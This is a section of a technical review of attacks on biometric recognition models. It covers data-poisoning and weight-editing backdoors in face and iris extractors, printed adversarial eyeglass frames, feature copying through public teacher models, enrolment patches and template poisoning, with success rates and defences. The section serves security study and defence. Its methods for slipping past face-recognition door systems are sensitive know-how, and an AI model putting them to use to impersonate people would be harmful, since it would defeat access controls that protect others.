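Searches found no iris backdoor experiment after the one by Yao and colleagues. They covered the preprint server arXiv, for backdoors in iris recognition, iris liveness detection and gaze estimation, and the wider web, for backdoors in learned iris models. There was no separate search for models that recognise people by the area around the eye.

In the closest later work on irises, Al-qudah and colleagues altered training images between rounds of training but left the labels unchanged. Using irises of 48 people, they reduced the average confidence of three networks by 15% to 25%, while a standard measure of accuracy fell by less than 2%. The attack has no trigger and doesn't let anyone pass as a chosen person, so it isn't a backdoor. Al-qudah and colleagues believed they were the first to test a training-time attack on iris recognition, but Yao and colleagues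 had done so four years earlier.

*SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in a model that estimates where a person is looking. The training data included photographs of faces with white squares pasted on, all labelled with the same gaze direction. Four participants then watched a red square move between the corners of a monitor. When they wore a piece of white tape on the face, the model's estimates were on average within two degrees of the attacker's chosen direction, compared with 10 to 19 degrees away without the tape. A real object can therefore activate a backdoor trained with pasted squares, but this model used pictures of the whole face and didn't identify anyone.

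The closest study on liveness detection is *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), in which a trigger makes a detector accept fake faces as live. A similar backdoor in an iris liveness detector could be serious, because the detector was what stopped the printed irises in the tests by Ogino and colleagues. The searches found no experiment on such a backdoor, on a trigger worn on the eye under near-infrared light, or on a backdoor in a learned iris model that compares embeddings.

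## Backdoors in models that compare faces they were never trained on

Attacks on closed-set classifiers tie the trigger to a name, but an open-set extractor outputs an embedding, not a name. Developers train the extractor with a final layer that has one output for each person in the training data, then remove that layer. The attacker therefore has to control the embedding that the extractor produces for a face with the trigger.

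Few researchers have tested backdoors in open-set models, which compare faces they were never trained on. In a table of ten studies of face recognition backdoors, Unnervik marked only two as fully open-set. One was his own, and the other was the coloured-light attack, whose open-set version left the model unchanged. He also found that open-set models need much longer training and more adjustment than closed-set ones, which may explain why other researchers avoided them.

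### Embeddings as directions

Open-set systems often compare the directions of two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The system accepts two faces as the same person if the similarity reaches a threshold.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512 and the threshold for a match were 0.6. Tomas, who works in the office, has the stored embedding (1, 0, 0). A new photograph of him gives (0.96, 0.28, 0), so the similarity is 0.96 and the door opens. Ruth, who isn't allowed in, has the embedding (0, 1, 0). Its similarity to Tomas's is 0, so the door stays shut. If a backdoor moves her embedding to (0.8, 0, 0.6) when she wears the trigger, the similarity rises to 0.8 and she gets in. If the backdoor moves it to (0, 0, 1) instead, she matches nobody until an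 embedding close to that one is stored.

Unnervik planted a backdoor that made one chosen impostor wearing a trigger match one chosen victim. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and clean accuracy was 86%. The method changes the impostor's label to the victim's, so the victim must be in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues therefore classify the attack as closed-set, even though the model outputs embeddings.

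### One face that matches everybody

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a backdoor that lets one attacker pass as anyone in the database, including people who enrol after he has tampered with the model. The trigger is his own face, so he doesn't have to wear a special accessory.

The attacked model passes two photographs through the same feature extractor, which produces a list of 1,792 features for each. It subtracts one list from the other and ignores the signs. Two further layers, also trained, turn these differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person. The system accepts the pair if the probability exceeds 0.5.

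The attacker controls the whole training process, as a company that sells trained models would. The training data consists of pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people". In a small share of these pairs, he replaces one photograph with a picture of himself and labels the pair "same person". Poisoning 1% of the more than 20 million pairs means changing over 200,000 of them, and he reuses the same ten pictures of himself throughout.

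Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They tested the models with three new photographs of each attacker, taken with different cameras and in different light. The system's 5,749 enrolled people came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection, and none were in the training data.

| Share of pairs poisoned by Guo and colleagues | Success with one photograph | Success within three attempts | Clean accuracy |
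|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 93.5–94.3% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 93.1–94.3% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% | 93.2–94.4% |

With 1% poisoning, a single attempt on LFW failed at least a fifth of the time, although Guo and colleagues describe the success rate as high. The only rate above 90% was 90.3%, in a separate test on faces from YouTube videos where the attacker had three attempts. The lowest success rate, 56%, came from a photograph taken from the side, whereas most of that attacker's training pictures showed him from the front. He could probably raise it by using more varied training pictures.

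The attack depends on the two trained layers that make the decision. Suppose one feature has the value 5 for the attacker and lies between 0 and 1 for everyone else. When the system compares the attacker with anyone else, the difference in that feature is at least 4, and in every other comparison it is at most 1. The last layers can learn to output "same person" whenever this difference exceeds 3. A plain cosine threshold can't learn this exception because it accepts a pair only if the two embeddings point in similar directions.

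Guo and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained only the decision layers, so the backdoor is entirely in those layers. A company could remove it by keeping the extractor and replacing the decision layers with a cosine-similarity threshold, which many open-set systems already use.

### Editing the last layer

An attacker can also tamper with an extractor without any training. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) edited only the last layer of FaceNet, a public extractor whose embeddings have 512 numbers. One edit makes the system fail to match photographs of a chosen person with each other, and another makes it confuse two chosen people. The attacker needs photographs of only these people. As in the master key attack, the trigger is a natural face.

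Photographs of one person produce embeddings that form a narrow cone around an average direction, v. The cones of different people are nearly perpendicular to one another, because a space with 512 dimensions has room for very many of them. To hide a person, the attacker removes the direction v from every embedding e. If v has length 1, the formula is

P(e) = e − (e · v) v

Suppose v is (0, 0, 1), and two photographs of the target give the embeddings (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0, 0.28, 0.96). Their similarity is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. The edit changes them to (0.28, 0, 0) and (0, 0.28, 0), whose similarity is 0. It removes what the photographs had in common and leaves only their differences, which point in many directions. If another person's photographs give (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0.96, 0, 0.28), their similarity changes only from 0.92 to 0.96. In 512 dimensions, a randomly chosen embedding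 loses on average 1/512 of its squared length, so the edit hardly affects other people.

To merge two people with average directions v₁ and v₂, the attacker removes the direction d = v₁ − v₂:

P(e) = e − ((e · d) / (d · d)) d

If v₁ is (1, 0, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1, 0), then d is (1, −1, 0), and both people's vectors become (0.5, 0.5, 0). A third person's vector at (0, 0, 1) does not change.

Merging shortens the average directions from 1 to about 0.71, while the scatter of individual photographs around them stays about the same, so the merged cone is wider than the original two. Two photographs of one target with a similarity of 0.8 before the edit would have about 0.6 after it, which only just reaches the threshold in the example. The attacker corrects this by stretching all embeddings along the shared direction by a factor of 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

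All these steps are matrix multiplications, so the attacker can multiply them into the last layer's weights. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original, and the attacker can publish it as a fine-tuned version. The edit removes one of the weight matrix's independent directions, which an inspector could detect by computing the matrix's rank. Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the lost direction with one unrelated to the targets.

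The experiments used versions of FaceNet trained on two face collections, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. Each combination in the table was tested with 100 attacks on randomly chosen targets. An attack succeeds if the model classifies two photographs of the hidden person as different people, or photographs of the two merged people as the same person. SLLFW is a harder version of LFW in which the pairs of different people look alike.

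| Training and test data in the tests by Zehavi and colleagues | Hiding one person | Merging two people | Clean accuracy before | After hiding | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 97.41% | 94.82% | 99.35% | 99.32% | 99.30% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 97.67% | 89.73% | 98.30% | 98.33% | 98.33% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 99.48% | 77.48% | 94.85% | 94.69% | 94.66% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 99.53% | 67.52% | 92.75% | 92.68% | 92.74% |

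An earlier weight-editing attack by Dumford and Scheirer, which Zehavi and colleagues cite for comparison, succeeded about 37% of the time on average.

The lookalike pairs in SLLFW led to a stricter threshold, which made merging less effective and hiding slightly easier. The attacker doesn't know which threshold a customer will choose, and a door that admits only 1 stranger in 10,000 may well need a stricter one than the LFW tests used. The 94.82% figure therefore probably overstates how well merging would work at such a door, while a hidden person would be at least as hard to recognise there.

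The two merged people don't have to look alike. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time, and three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities matched at least 98.14% of the time. One model can hold several edits, and different attackers could add them without knowing about one another. After Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities in the same extractor, the success rate for each was between 96.39% and 97.81%, and clean accuracy was 98.87%.

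With this edit, an attacker could merge his face with the finance director's, using photographs of her from the web. She wouldn't have to cooperate or appear in the training data, and he could walk up to the camera with a bare face. This makes the edit the closest open-set equivalent of the latent backdoor. However, the tests used existing photographs of celebrities and did not include anyone standing in front of a camera.

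### A region reserved for the trigger

All the attacks on extractors described so far work only for particular people. In an all-to-one attack, anyone who shows the trigger can pass as an insider who enrolled with it. Le Roux and colleagues found only one earlier all-to-one attack on modern extractors, published by Voth and colleagues in 2025, and it required the attacker to control the training procedure as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues tested whether poisoned photographs alone would be enough.

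The attacker adds the trigger to photographs of many people and labels them all as one person in the training data. Training moves the extractor's outputs for these photographs towards the direction that the temporary last layer has for that person. The developers later discard the layer, but the extractor still maps triggered faces to the same region. The insider doesn't need to look like the person whose label the attacker used.

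The researchers planted backdoors in five extractors: GhostFaceNetV2, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet. All were trained with methods that, like ArcFace, force a wide margin between different people. One trigger was a 15-by-15-pixel patch of random colours in the bottom right corner, covering about 1.8% of the face picture. Another was a faint wave pattern across the whole face.

When 5% of the training photographs were poisoned, triggered photographs of different people matched 100% of the time. This held for both triggers, all five extractors and all seven test collections, none of which the extractors had been trained on. This result is the clearest evidence that backdoors work in open-set models, at least with digital triggers on photographs fed directly into the extractor.

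Le Roux and colleagues report no loss of performance on images without the trigger. MobileFaceNet's accuracy on LFW was 99.5% with the patch backdoor and 99.6% without it. On a harder collection, with the threshold set to accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, the tampered model rejected 20.1% of genuine matches, compared with 15.3% for the clean model. For GhostFaceNetV2, the rejection rate was lower with the backdoor, at 26.3% compared with 30.7%. However, each tampered model started as a copy of the clean one and then trained for another 70 passes through the data, which could hide a small loss caused by the backdoor.

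### Fewer poisoned photographs

A poison rate of 5% is easy to notice, because one photograph in twenty has the same person's name in a dataset of thousands of people. Le Roux and colleagues also repeated the patch attack on MobileFaceNet with fewer poisoned photographs:

| Poison rate in the tests by Le Roux and colleagues | Attack success across seven test collections |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% |
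| 0.5% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack did slightly better at 0.05% than at 0.1%, so differences of a few points between models probably mean little, but the collapse at 0.01% is far too large to be chance.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the backdoor collapses because the extractor, which trains on batches of 1,024 photographs, forgets the trigger if too many batches contain no poisoned photograph. The backdoor still worked when 0.05% of the photographs were poisoned, a rate at which roughly 60% of batches contain none. At 0.01%, about 90% of batches contain none. If this explanation is right, the number of photographs an attacker needs to poison depends partly on the batch size, which the developer chooses.

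### Leaving the labels correct

An attacker who can't change labels can add the trigger to genuine photographs of one person. Le Roux and colleagues tried this with a rate of 30%, which is probably the share of that person's photographs. They define the rate as a share of the training dataset, but one person among thousands can't account for 30% of it. The ranges below cover the seven test collections.

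| Extractor in the tests by Le Roux and colleagues | Small patch, correct labels | Wave pattern, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% |
| RobFaceNet | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% |

The table omits IRSE50 because some of its published figures appear to be in the wrong rows. According to the text, the IRSE50 model with the patch and correct labels failed to learn ordinary face recognition properly.

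The patch probably failed because the extractor could already recognise the person from the face without learning the patch. When the poisoned photographs are wrongly labelled, the trigger is the only thing they have in common.

The results for the wave pattern look better, but some of the matches may not depend on the backdoor. In later tests of whole pipelines, Le Roux and colleagues also put this pattern on faces when the extractor was clean. Between 21% and 96% of the pairs that reached the extractor still matched, depending on its design. Much of the apparent success with correct labels may therefore come from the pattern itself, which causes a clean extractor to match different faces. With a small patch, only 2.9% of pairs matched on a clean MobileFaceNet, so the 100% result with wrong labels came from the backdoor.

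A third trigger, a large mask-like pattern, succeeded 100% of the time on MobileFaceNet when the training labels were correct. But its designers had computed it to deceive untampered extractors, so this result is weak evidence of the effect of poisoning.

### Why the master face attack failed on these extractors

Le Roux and colleagues also tried to remove the need for an insider by making a triggered face match many people who had enrolled normally. No attempt succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from poorly trained models. They cite a 2022 study by Terhörst and colleagues as evidence that master faces are also ineffective on untampered models. However, Guo and colleagues' master key reached 98% with a single photograph.

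The attacker's level of control doesn't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues let their attacker control the entire training process, but in one version of the later attack, the attacker could also change the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and still failed.

The way the systems compare faces is a better explanation. A trained decision layer can learn to accept one face in every comparison, but with a cosine threshold, the attacker's embedding must point in nearly the same direction as everybody else's. If two people are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an embedding at (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a similarity of 0.71 to both and passes a threshold of 0.6. If a third person is at (0, 0, 1), the embedding closest to all three is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which has a similarity of 0.58 to each and matches nobody. At a threshold of δ, one embedding can match at most 1/δ² mutually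 perpendicular embeddings. For 0.6 that is 2.8, so at most two people. Real embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, so the exact limit doesn't apply, but one embedding still can't be close to thousands of people spread in all directions.

Guo and colleagues trained their decision layers only to label pairs correctly, so the poisoned pairs taught those layers the backdoor directly. The extractors in the later study were harder to backdoor because they were trained with margin losses, which push the embeddings of different people apart.

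In one version of the master face attack, Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on random photographs and shuffled their labels. Because the trigger then doesn't predict the label, the extractor probably learns to place all triggered faces close together and away from other faces. The results fit this explanation. The attack failed on IRSE50, MobileFaceNet and ResNet50, where triggered faces matched normally enrolled people at most 0.1% of the time. But when both photographs had the trigger, the models trained with shuffled labels matched them 95.5% to 100% of the time, so the attack worked as an all-to-one backdoor.

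The other version leaves the labels correct and adds a term to the training loss, the average squared distance between ordinary and triggered embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, this distance is

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

If people's embeddings are spread in all directions, their average cosine similarity to any single point is close to 0, so the term stays near 2 wherever the extractor places the triggered faces. The extractor could reduce the term only by moving different people's embeddings closer together, which the margin loss penalises.

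### Extractors used as downloaded

Retraining the early layers removed the latent backdoor in the face tests, but a company that downloads an extractor and uses it without retraining it keeps every weight the attacker changed. Retraining the last layer might undo the edits of Zehavi and colleagues, because the earlier layers still compute the information the edits discard, but they did not report testing this.

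Standard accuracy tests wouldn't help much either. A company that tested the extractor on photographs of its staff would notice if the finance director didn't match herself, but it would discover that the extractor merged her identity with an attacker's only if the test included the attacker's photograph.

An all-to-one backdoor is harder to use because a person who enrolled normally has no stored embedding in the region where the model maps triggered faces. In the example with three numbers, triggered faces go to (0, 0, 1), while Tomas's stored embedding is (1, 0, 0), so Ruth can't match him by showing the trigger. If Tomas enrols wearing the trigger, the system stores an embedding near (0, 0, 1), and anyone with the same trigger can then pass as him.

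This arrangement has drawbacks for both of them. Tomas's bare face no longer matches his stored embedding, so he has to wear the trigger every time he comes to work, unless he also has an ordinary record. Ruth gets only the access that Tomas has, and the system records her visits under his name. An enrolment officer could prevent the attack by asking people to remove stickers and accessories.

The attacker may not need an insider if the person whose label they used in training later enrolls at the company in the normal way. Training pulls her ordinary photographs towards the same direction as the triggered ones, so a stranger with the trigger might match her. Le Roux and colleagues didn't report testing this, and the attacker would first have to get her photographs into the extractor's training data.

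## Attacks that leave the trained model unchanged

A company could avoid the backdoors described so far by training its own model on photographs it had checked, but it would still be exposed to attacks that exploit weaknesses in an untampered model. Some of these attacks are easier against companies that use a public model, because the attacker can download and study the same model.

### Printed eyeglass frames

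In the best-known example, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns on glossy paper, for about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses frames. Face recognition models then identified the wearers as other people.

The attacker knows the weights of the recognition model and has about 30 photographs of himself. A program draws the frames on each photograph x and adjusts their colours r to reduce

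Σ_x ℓ(f(x + r), c_t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term is the model f's error when the target, c_t, is treated as the correct answer. Reducing it makes the model more confident that the wearer is the target. The program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses move on the face.

The other two terms help the pattern survive printing and photography. TV measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. If a pixel differs from the one below it by 0.3 and from the one beside it by 0.4, it adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to TV. Differences of 0.03 and 0.04 add only 0.05, so this term favours smooth patches of colour. NPS penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and 30 printable colours, so the product is near zero if the colour is close to any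 of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. The calculation took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop.

Without these precautions, the pattern would probably be lost. When Sharif and colleagues let the program change the whole face in digital photographs, it succeeded every time with changes averaging 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, but printing and scanning a pattern altered each pixel by an average of 22.9 levels.

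The researchers tested the printed frames on two closed-set classifiers, which they made from VGG-Face by training only a new final layer. Three of the researchers wore the frames at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. The models already recognised all three, which made impersonation harder. The last column counts an attempt only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger one.

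| Wearer and target in the tests by Sharif and colleagues | People on the model's list | Success | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Bhagavatula as Sharif | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Sharif as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| Bauer as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| Sharif as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

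Results depended heavily on the pair of people. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of one in six may be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the threshold reduced both of those rates to zero. The threshold was also practical, at least for the smaller model, which still accepted 92.31% of genuine photographs and no ordinary impostors.

Sharif was the only person wearing glasses in the smaller model's training photographs, and normal-sized frames never stopped that model from recognising him. He needed frames that covered 10% of the picture instead of about 6%. Wenger and colleagues later found a similar effect with backdoors. Their sunglasses trigger was more selective when the training data included people who wore glasses.

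An attacker who doesn't know a model's weights can learn from its answers. Sharif and colleagues trained a ten-person model on Face++, a commercial recognition service that returned only the three most likely names and a confidence score for each. A search program tried different glasses, digitally added to a face image, and kept those that raised the target's score. It succeeded for all four pairs of people they tried, with averages ranging from 25 to 134 queries per pair. They didn't print these glasses. A door system that only opens or stays shut would give the program much less information, because it returns no scores.

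### Copying features through a public teacher

A student model's owner may keep its weights secret, but anyone can download its teacher. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes how to use the teacher to attack a student treated as a black box. The attack relies on the same frozen layers as the later latent backdoor attack, but the attacker changes the photograph instead of the teacher's weights.

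The attacker starts with a photograph x_s of himself and a photograph x_t of the target. He searches for an altered photograph x′ that solves

minimise D( T_K(x′), T_K(x_t) ), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

T_K is the output of the teacher's layer K, and D is the distance between two such outputs. The limit P on d, a measure of visible distortion, keeps the altered photograph looking like the original. If the student froze the first K layers, it would give two photographs with identical layer-K outputs the same name, because its later layers would receive identical numbers. In practice the outputs match only approximately, because the attacker can't change the photograph much.

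The main face test used VGG-Face as the teacher and a student that had only its last layer retrained, to recognise 65 other people. Wang and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 pairs of photographs, often of people who looked nothing alike. The student identified 92.6% of the altered photographs as the intended target. An attacker who only wanted to be mistaken for someone else tried five possible targets and used the closest match, which worked every time. The researchers couldn't see the changes when they inspected the photographs. Calculating each alteration took about two minutes on a graphics card.

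The attacker doesn't have to know exactly which layers were frozen in the student model. The attack still succeeded more than 88% of the time when it matched features at layer 13 or later, but only about 1% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to edges and lines, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture.

Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial examples, computed to make the teacher give a wrong name, but fewer than 0.3% of them fooled the students. A student reuses the teacher's features but not its list of names, so the attacker has to imitate the features directly. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes an attack on transfer learning that requires knowledge of only the public pretrained model.

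Wang and colleagues tested only digital photographs. The attack makes small changes across the whole face, like those that Sharif and colleagues judged too slight to print. It is therefore better suited to a system that accepts uploaded photographs than to one with a camera at a door.

### Finding out which teacher a company used

The attacker must know which teacher to download. Wang and colleagues worked out a test for students in which only the last layer was retrained. Such a student computes its scores as

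S(x) = W · T(x) + B

The student scores the names by computing W·T(x) + B, where T(x) is the list of features from the frozen layers, W contains the last layer's weights, and B is a list of constants, one for each name. For each candidate teacher, the attacker computes a picture whose features under that teacher are all close to zero. If the candidate is the right teacher, W·T(x) is also close to zero, so the scores are close to the constants in B, which happen to be nearly equal. If it is the wrong teacher, some names score much higher than others, as with any other picture.

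He measures this difference with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. With four names, it is 0 if they share the total equally and 0.75 if one gets the whole total. Wang and colleagues tested seven students, each made from a different teacher. The coefficient was at most 0.058 with the right teacher and at least 0.443 with a wrong one. The test even distinguished two releases of the same Google model.

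The attacker needs the scores for every name on the list, and a door doesn't display them. But he could often guess the teacher, because there are few to choose from. Wang and colleagues trained students by following the official transfer learning tutorials of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Against students that classified flowers or insects rather than faces, with only the last layer retrained, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time for Google's tutorial, 99.4% for Microsoft's and 88.0% for Facebook's.

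### Why retraining doesn't reliably help

Retraining is a less dependable defence against these attacks than against the latent backdoor, which Yao and colleagues removed completely in their tests by retraining the early layers. Wang and colleagues retrained every layer of two models. The attack then succeeded only 1.1% of the time on a model that recognised 102 kinds of flower, but 87.4% of the time on the student from Facebook's tutorial. They attribute the higher rate to the tutorial's training, which was so short and gentle that the weights barely changed. That student also had only two categories, ants and bees, so any mistake counted as a success for the attacker.

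*Renofeation* (2020) reports more generally that an attack designed for students with only the last layer retrained can also deceive students whose owners retrained every layer. Models trained from random weights were much more robust but often much less accurate. For faces, even ordinary retraining of every layer can greatly reduce accuracy. The 65-person student was 98.55% accurate when Wang and colleagues trained only the last layer, and 75.85% when they trained all 16 layers.

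They tested two defences designed for this attack. One deletes random pixels from each incoming photograph, classifies it three times and takes the majority answer. The other retrains every layer of the student with an added penalty that forces its features away from the teacher's. These are the results for faces:

| Defence in the tests by Wang and colleagues | Clean accuracy | Passing as a chosen person | Passing as anybody else |
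|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Deleting about 40% of pixels | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Moving features away from the teacher's | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |

Nearly a third of attempts to imitate a chosen person still succeeded against the second defence, which is far too many for a system that controls a door, although Wang and colleagues call the defence highly effective against such attacks. It reduces accuracy less than deleting pixels does and stops the attacker from identifying the teacher, but the retraining took two hours instead of several minutes. Combining students of several teachers and taking a majority vote might work better, but Wang and colleagues only proposed this, and they warned that an attacker might be able to fool all the students at once.

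### Patterns made on one model and used on another

Feature copying requires the attacker to have the right teacher. If he can't find it, he can compute a pattern on whatever face model he has and hope it works on the company's. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, measured how often this succeeds. They computed a patch on a small model called MobileFace, using 50 celebrity photographs, so that anyone with the patch would match one particular enrolled person. They then pasted it onto 500 other faces from each of four collections and tested six open-set models:

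| Faces in the tests by Chen, Shen and colleagues | MobileFace (used to make the patch) | CASIA-Softmax | IR50-SphereFace | IR50-Softmax | ShuffleNetV1 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 96.8% | 68.9% | 67.0% | 63.2% | 32.8% | 23.6% |
| LFW | 93.5% | 85.5% | 71.2% | 43.3% | 17.8% | 23.5% |
| AgeDB | 87.7% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| CALFW | 81.8% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

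The patch often worked on other models, but not reliably. Its success rate on CASIA-Softmax ranged from 13.7% to 85.5%, depending on whose faces carried it. Ogino and colleagues' altered iris images were similarly unpredictable on unfamiliar programs.

These figures may understate what a determined attacker could do. The same patch had to work for every wearer, whereas Sharif and colleagues computed new frames for each one. Chen, Shen and colleagues also included this attack as a comparison for their own method, so they had little reason to improve it. However, they used a similarity threshold of 0.35 for all six models, and fewer wearers would pass a stricter one.

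### Enrolling with the pattern on

Despite its name, the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA) involves no tampering with the model. An insider enrols while wearing a computed patch over the eyes, and anyone who later wears the same patch can match the insider's record.

An ordinary adversarial patch has to bring the wearer's embedding close to that of the target's bare face. The attacker computes a patch p that increases

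cos( f(x_i + p), f(x_v) )

Here x_i is a photograph of any wearer, x_v is a photograph of the enrolled person, and the plus sign means that the patch covers part of the face. In FIBA, the enrolled person wears the patch as well, so the attacker instead increases

cos( f(x_i + p), f(x_v + p) )

This is much easier. In the earlier example with three numbers, Tomas has the embedding (1, 0, 0), Ruth has (0, 1, 0), and the door opens at a similarity of 0.6. Suppose the patch adds 2 to the third number of every embedding. Ruth's embedding becomes (0, 1, 2), which still has a similarity of 0 to Tomas's bare face. But if Tomas enrolled with the patch, his stored embedding is (1, 0, 2). The similarity is then 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8, and Ruth gets in.

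The patch covers the eyes because recognition models rely heavily on that part of the face. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that simply masking the eyes and nose in photographs of different people made the models rate the faces as much more similar. The patch hides the features that distinguish wearers and replaces them with features they share.

The attacker doesn't need photographs of the people who will use the patch, as they would with UniID, an older enrolment attack. According to Chen, Shen and colleagues, UniID's success falls almost to zero with ten attackers. The same geometry that limits master face attacks probably explains the drop.

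Chen, Shen and colleagues first tested FIBA digitally, again computing the patch on MobileFace. When the 50 photographs came from CelebA-HQ, the patch succeeded between 92% and almost 100% of the time on the other five models. With photographs from LFW, the range was 52% to 86%. A fall to 52% is large, though they call the decrease with other collections slight. They compare these figures with the rate at which bare faces of different people matched, which was at most 1.53%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern and how much from covering the eyes.

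To attack commercial services, the researchers computed the patch on five public models together. They also simulated changes in colour, position and focus so the patch would work when printed. In the live test, five volunteers acted as insiders and five others wore the printed patches, giving 25 pairs per service.

| Service in the tests by Chen, Shen and colleagues | Digital photographs | Digital enrolment, live attempt | Live enrolment, live attempt |
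|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.60% | 60% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.66% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.55% | 16% | 8% |

With 25 pairs, one success changes a result by four percentage points, so the differences between the two live columns mean little. The differences between services are much larger. Huawei's result is partly due to its strict threshold, since its service required a score of 0.93 for a match and the digital attempts averaged 0.90. On ArcSoft, the attack also worked in dim and bright light and with the camera up to 20 degrees to either side. The patches fooled three door terminals with liveness checks, though two of them only some of the time.

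Chen, Shen and colleagues tried to defend a model by training it to separate faces carrying the same disturbance. The similarity between patched faces fell at first, but as training continued it rose again and the model became worse at recognising ordinary faces. They also recommend checking enrolment photographs for patches, which would address the problem more directly because FIBA fails if the insider has to enrol with a bare face. In their survey, users reported that they usually enrolled unsupervised, and some systems let people upload their own photographs.

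### Drawing a stored template towards the attacker

Some systems update a person's template, the stored reference data, after enrolment because faces age and people grow beards. They add new pictures to the template when those pictures match it with high confidence. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, shows how an attacker can exploit these updates. The attacker presents a series of altered versions of his face, each close enough to the template for the system to accept it. Each accepted picture moves the template slightly closer to his own face, until the system accepts him without any alteration.

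Suppose embeddings are directions on a sheet of paper. Tomas's template is at 0 degrees and Ruth's bare face is at 90 degrees. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the system accepts any picture within about 53 degrees of the template. After each match, it moves the template halfway to the new picture.

1. Ruth presents an altered face at 50 degrees. The system accepts it and moves the template to 25 degrees.
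2. She presents another at 75 degrees, which is 50 degrees from the template. The system accepts it and moves the template to 50 degrees.
3. Her bare face is now only 40 degrees from the template, so the door opens for her.

Tomas is 50 degrees from the new template and can still get in, so he has no reason to complain. A real system would probably give each new picture less weight, so Ruth would need more steps.

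When the attacker knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert a picture. When the attacker had to prepare the pictures on a different network, it succeeded in about 15%, which again shows that these attacks transfer poorly between models. Lovisotto and colleagues also built a detector that looks for updates that keep moving a template in the same direction. It caught more than 99% of attacks after two inserted pictures. Ordinary changes such as ageing can also move a template steadily in one direction, which can cause false alarms. When the detector was set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, both rates were between 7% and 14%.

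### How these attacks compare with backdoors

Replacing a tampered teacher model with a genuine copy removes a latent backdoor but does not prevent feature copying, which works on the genuine copy. The most direct remedies for FIBA and template poisoning are changes to how the company enrols people and updates their records.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker wears or submits | What removes or reduces the weakness |
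|---|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames | The recognition model's weights, or many detailed answers from it | Frames computed for one wearer and one target | A confidence threshold stopped the weaker impersonations but not the stronger ones |
| Feature copying | The public teacher and a photograph of the target | A digital photograph with slight changes across the whole face | Forcing the student's features away from the teacher's cut success to about 31% |
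| FIBA | An insider who can enrol, and some public face models | A printed patch over the eyes | Requiring a bare face at enrolment |
| Template poisoning | A system that updates its templates automatically | Several altered versions of the attacker's face, then the bare face | Turning off automatic updates, or checking their direction |
| Latent backdoor | The teacher's weights before the company downloads it, and a photograph of the target | A computed square, so far tested only digitally | Using an untampered teacher, or retraining the layers the backdoor depends on |
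| All-to-one backdoor in an extractor | The extractor's training data, and an insider who can enrol | The trigger used in training, so far tested only digitally | Using an untampered extractor, or requiring a bare face at enrolment |

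## Complete recognition pipelines and deployed systems

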